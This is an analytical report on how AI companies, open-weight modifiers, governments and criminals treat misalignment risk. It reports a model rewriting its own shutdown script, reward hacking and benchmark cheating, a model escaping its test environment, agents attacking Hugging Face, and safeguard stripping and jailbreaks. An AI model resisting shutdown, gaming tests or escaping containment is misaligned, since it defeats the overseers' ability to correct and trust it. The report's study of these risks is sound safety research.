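xAI suggests that believing AI is dangerous isn't enough to make a company careful. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI partly out of worry about AI, signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause, and announced xAI that July. In its framework, xAI treats loss of control as one of two main risks, alongside malicious use. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team or of continuing work on existential safety at the company. Between the last two editions of the institute's index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and for the first time it did not return the questionnaire.

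xAI is now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Its founder, Elon Musk, still warns about AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in September 2026 he, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for companies to moderate the development of advanced AI. Musk knows of the risk and appears to believe in it, but his company does so little that outsiders can see that its conduct is hard to tell apart from that of a company whose founder thinks misalignment is nonsense.

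Meta, one of the later arrivals that Yudkowsky feared in 2021, is a more hopeful case. The second version of its framework, from April 2026, plans for catastrophes from loss of control as well as from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It describes the study of loss of control as still at an early stage. Meta was also the only company whose overall grade rose between the last two editions. The reviewers still failed it on existential safety and pointed out that the framework gives Meta's board no power over releases.

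The French company Mistral came last. The reviewers wrote that its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI, sometimes dismiss them, and have set out no strategy for control or alignment. This is the clearest dismissal of misalignment risk among the nine companies, although Mistral didn't answer the questionnaire and may do more in private.

The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model that Mistral is building for European banks that can't get Anthropic's. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a hearing at the French National Assembly, "We must have control over this technology." He meant that France should not depend on an American supplier, and nothing in the article suggests that he was thinking about whether the system itself would obey. A buyer who wants independence may regard a domestic model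 as the safe choice without asking for evidence that it is aligned.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai

Chinese companies started with few of these practices. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their Seoul commitments, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of domestic pledges. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a research firm's review of 857 models that nine Chinese developers had released by mid-September 2026. The firm's analysts could match a published safety result to 31 models, and only nine of those 31 had one by launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

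DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is therefore a considerable change. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a Chinese press report, explains that it covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed ones. There are three levels:

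- A model that poses less risk than the strongest open-weight model may go online and DeepSeek may publish its parameters.
- A model at or above that point, but below the leading closed models, has to meet extra conditions before an open release.
- Above that, DeepSeek won't publish the parameters unless it has documented a safety margin between the model and its red lines.

A committee of at least seven people from management, the safety and legal teams, and several other departments oversees the policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that online release and open-weight release need separate approvals.

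Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense for misuse, since a criminal who can already download an equally dangerous model gains little from another. It makes much less sense for misalignment, because a second misaligned system adds another chance of disaster whatever the first one does. Also, if a careless company publishes a riskier model, riskier DeepSeek models can then qualify for the policy's easiest level. DeepSeek published the policy too recently for anyone to have seen it applied to a release.

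Concordia AI, a small outside safety organisation, clearly supplied part of the content of DeepSeek's policy and did some of the company's model testing. DeepSeek paid Concordia to evaluate its V4 Pro model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that in one test the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 40% of the time, or 12% with DeepSeek's filters in place. Eight days after the results came out, DeepSeek published its policy, which refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek must have started work on the policy before then, so the results probably didn't prompt it.

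To limit misuse, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company said it did not want to publish open weights that would push hacking ability beyond the existing frontier. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. For safety, the company made its product worse at something some customers want. Another company, Z.ai, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

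There is less sign of progress on misalignment. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported from its monitoring of leading models that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos, Moonshot's filtering and most published tests also concern misuse, a risk that governments and customers readily understand.

Chinese engineers know that their models misbehave. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville found that their technical papers describe reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task properly, and agents that exploited network access or crashed internal systems. But Colville also found that many laboratories withhold details of their safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. Z.ai once kept a public list of security flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said that future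 findings would go to state databases. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, participants at the Shanghai conference said that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, which mainly cover information security and politically sensitive content.

### What separates the careful companies from the rest?

The three youngest of the nine companies, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, all started in 2023 and took the bottom three places. If age made no difference, that would happen by chance once in 84 times. But with only nine companies and at least five explanations to try, some pattern like this was likely to turn up. Anthropic also came first although it only started in 2021. And if newcomers simply needed time, their grades should be rising, but the grades of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all fell between the last two editions. The panel may have become stricter,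 though, since OpenAI's grade fell too.

Company size explains less. Mistral is smaller than its American rivals and came last, but Apple, one of the most valuable companies in the world, came last in the White House study. xAI had the money for a safety team, but having money doesn't give a company a reason to spend it on safety.

The companies also don't divide neatly by country. The three that failed are American, Chinese and French, and Mistral, the French one, is based in the European Union, which has the most demanding AI law of the three jurisdictions. Chinese companies may look worse than they are because they publish less. Some people who spoke to the Asia Society also argued that American limits on chip exports leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests.

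The three leaders sell access to closed models, whereas Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have built much of their business around open weights. A company that runs its own models can monitor them, and it takes the blame when they misbehave. But some of the index's indicators, such as one on stopping customers from training away a model's safeguards, favour closed models by design. xAI still failed, even though its main models are closed.

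The remaining explanation is founders' beliefs. People who took the dangers of AGI seriously founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the top three, while Mistral, whose leaders play the dangers down, came last. xAI is again the exception. It seems to lack the top three's staff of safety researchers, who turn the founders' worry into tests and rules and can complain or leave if the company ignores them. This difference best fits both studies, since the companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum employed such researchers before the forum existed, but the explanation rests heavily on one counterexample, xAI. If it is right, a later builder who has read all the arguments and believes them may still do very little, particularly when working alone.

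### From billion-dollar companies to small ones

A company a thousandth the size of a $10 billion AI developer would be worth $10 million and might employ a few dozen people. It would not face most of the pressures that large companies face, and could skip their safety practices without anyone noticing. Governments invited well-known developers to Seoul, and the Future of Life Institute chooses its companies mainly from the top of a capability ranking. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice applies only to providers of the most advanced models (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

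Small firms will therefore probably do no more than the large companies have done when a safety practice is expensive. Only three of the nine large companies got better than an F for existential safety, so the initial estimate of the share of small firms that will do serious work on misalignment should be below one in three, and probably well below. The three young model developers in the White House study also support a low estimate, and they were already much larger than the small firms considered here.

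A start-up could, however, use METR's template to publish a respectable safety framework in a few days, and would have a reason to if a customer or investor asked for one. Published frameworks might even become more common as builders get smaller, while revealing less about what those builders do.

Small firms could be more careful than this suggests, because they may retrain a model that already has good safety training, and they can hire outsiders, as G42 did with SaferAI and DeepSeek did with Concordia. But SaferAI and Concordia worked closely with one company at a time. If 500 small firms each wanted an evaluation like DeepSeek's, somebody would have to automate most of the work.

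## How careful are open-weight developers and the people who modify their models?

A small firm that can't get an evaluation like DeepSeek's will depend on whatever testing the original developer of its model did, and so will anyone else who starts from open weights. These builders get their models either from the organisations that train them and publish the weights, or from a much larger group of people who modify published models and share them, often as a hobby.

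### Testing before release

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposes four evaluation approaches that account for the particular risks of open models. Only one family's evaluations satisfied all four, and most families' satisfied none.

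Stephen Casper, one of the reviewers, had already co-written a longer paper on why open models need different treatment, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). It gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI withdrew the update, but it could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. People can also switch off the filters around an open model and retrain the model itself, so a developer who tests only the released version learns little about the versions people will use.

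To check for misuse, a developer therefore has to alter its own model as an attacker would and test the result. A similar check for misalignment would involve retraining the model as an ordinary customer might, perhaps on a company's invoices, and testing whether it still reports honestly on its own work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that when well-meaning users accidentally weaken a model's safety training, standard evaluations often miss the damage.

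The RAND result is a little less damning than it sounds. The reviewers published their criteria in May 2026, after all 37 model families had come out, so developers could not have used them as a checklist. Some developers may also have run tests they never published. But a company that had thought hard about what strangers would do with its model would probably have met at least one of the four criteria anyway.

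OpenAI had shown in August 2025 that this kind of testing is possible. Before releasing gpt-oss, it retrained the model to be as capable as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking. According to its paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the altered model still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, and METR believed that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent. This was serious work, but it tested for misuse rather than misalignment, and OpenAI, which mainly sells closed models, is not a typical open-weight developer.

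Outsiders often have to take other developers at their word. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), Google said its open models go through rigorous internal safety tests, and a person close to Meta said the company holds back versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient protections. But Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Meta released its most advanced open models without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework. They also found no common standard for when a model is safe to publish, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

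Independent tests can also come too late. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai had released it.

### Misuse and misalignment tests give different rankings

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

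SaferAI's result is strong evidence that Z.ai had done little to prevent misuse of GLM-5.2. But doing whatever a user asks is not a sign that a model has aims its developer did not intend, so the test doesn't show whether Z.ai takes misalignment seriously. Closed models also fail misuse tests, though their owners can fix them. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

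The security company Gray Swan launched a broader comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, on 1 December 2026. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models did worst. Among the tracker's agent tests, that is true for prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, but false for reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives figures for both tests. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also tests models for cheating with its CheatBench, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports the results.

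| Test | Kind of risk | Low failure rates | High failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, prompt injection | Security | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% (closed) | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% (open); Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7% (open) |
| Gray Swan, reward hacking | Misalignment | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% (closed) | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% (closed); Grok 4.7, 50.9% (closed) |
| CheatBench | Misalignment | Claude Opus 5.5, 11% (closed) | Grok, 78% (closed); Gemini, 75% (closed); DeepSeek, 75% (open) |

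An agent that falls for hidden instructions is obeying the wrong person, which is a security failure. Reward hacking is much closer to misalignment, though it can be a mild form, because the agent pursues a high score instead of doing the work its developer wanted. Mantas Mazeika, who helped build CheatBench, said that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes control its cheating.

These figures include too few open models to give an average for them, but they show that closed models can cheat as much as open ones. Google's models are among the best on one of Gray Swan's tests and the worst on the other. How often a model cheats seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on whether the developer released its weights. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a similar pattern over time. Risk scores for hacking, biology and chemistry rose and then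 fell in the open-weight families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, while the sharp rise in loss-of-control risk was in xAI's Grok.

The scores don't directly measure developers' attitudes, since a developer may worry about cheating but lack the skill to prevent it. Gray Swan (2026) also has a possible conflict of interest because it does private testing for AI companies, although it pays for its public tests itself and has a published policy on such conflicts. All these results describe models as their developers released them, whereas a later builder may be using a copy that several other people have modified.

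### What careful open developers have done

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3 than it had been with GLM-5.2 two months earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws and that, by the company's own figures, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one hacking test. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters because of the hacking risk, and that it studied the model's reward hacking and tried to prevent it. The work on reward hacking is one of the few precautions by an open-weight developer that are relevant to misalignment. It also has a commercial benefit, since customers don't want an agent that fakes its results.

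Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This has a big advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because removing the refusals doesn't restore the missing knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that when one team filtered out text about biological hazards, the model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models protected only by methods applied after the main training. The best methods for removing knowledge after training withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power for training, though it also threw out many harmless documents.

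But filtering has had mixed results. Casper and colleagues report that it can work well for whole fields of science but was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss. It also doesn't give lasting protection against simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. Misalignment is a tendency too, and there is no separate body of text on it that a developer could leave out. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without harmful data might be too naive to notice when somebody was using it maliciously. Filtering may therefore do a good deal to prevent bioterrorism but very little to make an AGI honest.

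Some companies publish free tools for other people's models. Mistral released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, and Cisco released Antares, a set of models that look for security flaws in code. Mistral's leaders play down the dangers of advanced AI, so Shieldstral shows that a company can work on misuse while dismissing misalignment. Gray Swan's tracker is more useful here because it includes the reward-hacking test, which a small firm could use to compare models before choosing one to retrain.

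### How many altered models are in circulation?

People can remove an open-weight model's safeguards quickly and cheaply, and they no longer need much expertise. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), found 3,471 models on Hugging Face from which people had deliberately removed safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies in formats that suit ordinary computers, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Excluding copies, people published about 89 of these models a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated the work, and about 338 a month afterwards.

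An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on the same site, or about 1.7%. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. 10a Labs used a different method, so its lower figure doesn't mean that the number has fallen. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated tool, told the Financial Times in 2026 that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times.

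None of these figures measures the number of users. One person may download dozens of models, automated systems download them too, and many copies probably sit unused. 10a Labs also used an AI model to classify what it found, without having people check the answers. But even if only one download in a hundred led to regular use, Lin and colleagues' total would imply more than a million regularly used copies.

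10a Labs examined 1,643 public applications that use or recommend the models. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were security tools and 16% were for document processing. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, such as tools for committing fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. Private applications could be quite different, because criminals have good reason not to publish theirs.

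### Why people remove the safeguards

Some users are tired of refusals. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) mentions complaints that ordinary chatbots turn down harmless requests. It also describes security researchers who need a model that will discuss attacks, and police who might use one to simulate terrorism. Other people want pornography or help with a crime.

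Weidmann's own reasons are political. He objects to a very small group of companies deciding what is acceptable, which he says creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also thinks that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they would keep their power forever.

A person could hold any of these views and still fear misalignment. A security researcher might remove a model's refusals and also test whether it lies about its work. Someone who shares Weidmann's worry about concentrated power might be just as worried about an AGI that takes power for itself. Weidmann's statements about the nature of AI are better evidence of his beliefs than his software is. He told NPR that AI models are tools, much like a search engine. Field found a similar view, that AI is a controllable tool, among researchers who think the risks are overstated. But Weidmann was answering a question about criminals,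 and he may have more to say about systems that act on their own.

We would have better evidence if we knew whether the people who alter models test for anything besides refusals. One company that commissioned an altered model reported that the model refused only 2.2% of requests, which shows what the company's customers want to know. Neither 10a Labs nor Lin and colleagues recorded how many producers of altered models test for deception or cheating. If hardly any do, that would fit the description of dismissal in an open-weight community, where people judge popular versions by benchmark scores alone.

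People who modify open-weight models may ignore misalignment because many of the models are weak. About 41% of the altered models that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop and much weaker than the leading systems. Someone who ignores misalignment in a model like that takes little risk, and might be more careful with an AGI. The community's speed is less reassuring. Weidmann says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, which left almost no time to find out what else the change did to the model. If people treat the first open-weight AGI the same way, altered versions will spread before anyone has tested them for misalignment.

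A few people have a lot of influence over which models spread. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them, which made 2,905, takes requests from the public. Thirty percent of the applications use a single family of altered models, largely because a popular download service offers it by default. Safe defaults might therefore work even among people who modify models. If the busiest account ran a standard deception test on every model it compressed, more than a third of the copies would come with a result, and the account would not have to restore any refusals.

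### Open safety research

Publishing a model's parameters also lets outsiders study misalignment in it. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones. With a closed model, researchers can usually see only its answers, and the owner can change the model during an experiment.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* is an outside replication of work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who had reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became misaligned in other ways. The outside researchers followed the original experiment as closely as the public details allowed, found some of the same effect, and set out to share a cheap version that others could use. Navaie found this kind of replication missing from alignment papers.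 It is also useful to later builders, since someone who retrains an AGI by rewarding it for finished tasks could produce the same fault.

Chinese researchers, who work close to many of the main open-weight developers, also study these dangers. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed AI models for strategic deception and self-replication, alongside hacking and manipulation.

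A hobbyist may never read any of this research, so openness probably informs careful builders more than it changes how careless ones behave.

### The American exemption

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme under which AI companies could give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August the White House told leading AI companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* and in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

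Supporters of the exemption argue that open models are valuable and that testing them would achieve little. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI has a "tremendous role", and that formal regulation would stifle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA says that open models help security, and Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Supporters can also point to a 2024 US government review. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that the review found the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The review also recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor open models and to act as they became more capable.

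Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both camps have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, while Anthropic sells a closed model that competes with them.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes the most detailed case against exempting open-weight models from the review. He notes that Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, according to security researchers, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. Meta's closed model Muse Spark did break into another company's systems, and Meta plans to publish the parameters of a later version. MacCarthy sees no reason why publication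 should exempt that version from the tests a closed model would face.

Testing an open model for misalignment can be useful even if criminals will strip out its safeguards. Most people who retrain an AGI will want it to be honest with them, so they would benefit from knowing whether the original deceives its users. One test of the original could inform thousands of builders, though it would not replace tests of their own versions. The usual objection, that testing is pointless because criminals will remove the safeguards, is reasonable about misuse but much weaker about misalignment. MacCarthy answers it by noting that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, and that this is no reason to leave them out.

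Including open models might not have produced that information. The Next Web describes the programme as a review of hacking risk, so it would mostly have covered misuse. The government could also do little about a model that failed unless it could restrict access to the model. MacCarthy thinks it could, because most people get large models through American companies such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But the record with small models is discouraging. One of the three busiest accounts in 10a Labs' study has since disappeared from Hugging Face, and copies of its models still circulate. A ban would work better on an AGI too large for a home computer, because most people would have to rent the machines to run it. The ban would become less effective as hardware got cheaper, which is also when the number of later builders would be growing fastest.

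## What would states and criminal groups want from an AGI's safety?

Intelligence agencies and gangs need a system that does what they tell it, so they have a selfish reason to worry about misalignment, however little they care about anyone else. Companies also answer to customers, employees and regulators, and even a hobbyist may care what other hobbyists think, but an agency or a gang can ignore most of these people.

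### When is self-interest enough?

Suppose a gang uses an AGI to run a fraud, and the system starts diverting part of the takings to its own account. The gang will probably notice within weeks, because it is losing money, and will fix the system or get rid of it. An army would likewise reject a drone that fired on its own troops in trials. Both failures are visible, come early and hurt the people who can correct them.

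Self-interest gives builders much less reason to make an AGI safe unless all three conditions hold. A gang has no reason to check whether its system also copies itself onto strangers' computers if the fraud still makes money. A defence ministry's planning system might behave well through ten years of exercises and disobey only in a war, once the generals depend on it too heavily to switch it off. The ministry would care a great deal about that failure, but it would have had no warning. Karnofsky calls this kind of failure the King Lear problem.

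A builder that foresees the danger may still spend too little on preventing it, because other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, which makes it worth $1 billion to the world. A country that would bear 5% of the damage gains $50 million from the precaution and should pay for it, while a gang that would lose $10 million gains only $100,000 and has no selfish reason to. Large states should therefore be more careful than gangs, because they have more to lose. The gang would also have a lot to lose in a disaster that killed everyone, but this would affect its choice only if it believed such a disaster could happen.

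The difference between obedience and safety for others is clearest when a model refuses a request. A gang that wants to attack a power station will see a model's refusal to help as disobedience, even though the developer intended it. If the gang retrains the model, it may test very carefully whether the model now follows orders but never check what else the retraining changed.

### What Beijing and Washington say

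Officially, the Chinese state takes misalignment seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on governing AI. It warns that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect during an intelligence explosion, and that this could threaten human survival. The essay presents this as a danger of AI in general rather than a defect of American systems.

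The idea had already appeared in Chinese policy. The Straits Times traces it to a September 2024 safety framework, prepared under the guidance of China's internet regulator, which said that a future AI might replicate itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A third version came out in September 2026 and, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), warns of a self-accelerating trend that could take AI beyond human control.

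It is less clear what follows from these warnings. The *Qiushi* essay calls for red lines, monitoring and emergency plans. But it says distrust between the great powers is blocking joint work on military AI and risk assessment, and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It also warns that a misjudgement by an AI command system could quickly escalate a conflict, but doesn't discuss how China's own forces guard against this. When American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and CNA reports that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable. An official can believe, without contradiction, both that an uncontrolled AI would be a catastrophe and that the Chinese state would never lose control of one.

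Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies debate. While acknowledging the need for balance, he said that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". A later builder who reasoned this way would put off caution until its system was already dangerous.

American statements have changed more from month to month. Before the September summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). By the end of the visit, the two countries had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).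 After the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

That agreement is little evidence of whether either leader believes in misalignment, because a government may want a human involved so that somebody is accountable, or so that a software error doesn't start a war. Human approval is also weak protection against a system that has misled the person giving it. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes the agreement as covering both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The narrower version would leave out many smaller decisions that lead up to a major action.

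### What the Pentagon requires

Testing rules are better evidence than speeches because they set out what officials must do. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from its operator. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. The department must also be able to deactivate any system that shows unintended behaviour.

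For weapons, these rules come fairly close to giving someone both the duty to look for misalignment and the authority to halt the work, but they are written more for malfunctions and unintended attacks than for a system with aims of its own.

But they don't cover cyber operations, unarmed platforms or anything that isn't a weapon. An AGI could do most of its military work in those areas, by hacking, planning and reading intelligence. The Pentagon's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also leaves out decision aids that don't physically act. For the systems it does cover, it warns that black-box AI components perform in unknown ways in untested situations, and that when no human is in control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

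A weapon's label matters too, because semi-autonomous weapons generally don't need the senior approvals. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy, although they can act with full autonomy.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, covers a much wider range of systems. It requires all AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to a definition of alignment. It directs agencies to prioritise research on these qualities and gives defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods. It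 also orders the 2023 weapons rules to be updated within 90 days.

However, the memorandum tells agencies to prepare for incidents, which it defines as degraded performance and lost or leaked data, including from malfunctions and enemy attacks. A system that competently pursued the wrong aim wouldn't fit that definition well. The order is also largely about speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. A month earlier, the Pentagon had announced agreements to run eight AI companies' products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

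Wanting obedience can work against safety. One clause requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, links this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An army has good reason to fear that a supplier will switch off a tool during a battle. But while OpenAI could withdraw its faulty update to GPT-4o on its own authority, a developer that discovered its model was misaligned could not do the same for a model in military use. It would have to wait until officials believed its warning and approved the withdrawal.

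Meanwhile, the military is planning for less human control. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new version foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later its planners received near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

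The Pentagon is stricter about its own software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under rules that took effect in September 2026, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any change AI makes to functions critical for safety or security. A self-interested department would be expected to do this, since problems with bad code usually appear early and affect the department that wrote it.

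The American record therefore shows a government that knows it could lose control of a system, has written down partial precautions, and is in a hurry. It is the best-documented case, and other states may do better or worse. The Chinese military publishes much less about how it tests its systems, so Beijing's stronger language is harder to check against its practice.

### Accidents that nobody hears about

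Two days after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic started searching its own records for something similar. A secret programme could also learn from that disclosure, but it wouldn't disclose its own failures. If ten states trained their systems in ways that shared a hidden flaw, the same accident could happen ten times, rather than once, unless the first state to discover the flaw told the others. Public reports also can't help much with failures that occur only in military or intelligence work.

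The proposed incident channel between Washington and Beijing is meant for this problem. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* says that the United States proposed notifications about AI incidents that could threaten national security, but that mistrust and competition raise doubts about whether the two sides would use them. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffs it and how much each government prioritises it. A state that reported an accident would reveal what it was building and that it had lost control of it. It would therefore probably report only accidents that were already spreading across the border, and not near misses, which offer lessons with less harm.

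A secret programme can still learn from its own mistakes. The American armed forces run confidential safety investigations, in which witnesses can admit errors without giving evidence that could be used to punish them. But these investigations work only if the investigators can reach everyone involved, and secret programmes often divide their staff so that few people see the whole project. An engineer who noticed odd behaviour in one part of an AGI project might not be allowed to ask whether another team had seen it too.

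### Criminals mostly borrow

Most of the public evidence suggests that criminals rent or download AI instead of training their own. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold to criminals as WormGPT and found that they ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. In February 2026 Google's threat analysts also reported that Xanthorox, which its seller had advertised as a custom-built AI, relied on other companies' products, including Google's Gemini.

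Criminals seem to want skill, speed and cheap labour. In August 2025 Anthropic described one who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them, and another who could not have written ransomware unaided but was selling it for $400 to $1,200. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that malicious users were mostly adding AI to their existing methods to move faster. By June 2026 Anthropic was documenting malicious users who relied on Claude for increasingly complex stages of hacking operations, according to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026).

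These reports cover only people the companies caught on their own services. They leave out gangs that run a downloaded model on their own machines, the kind that most resembles a later builder.

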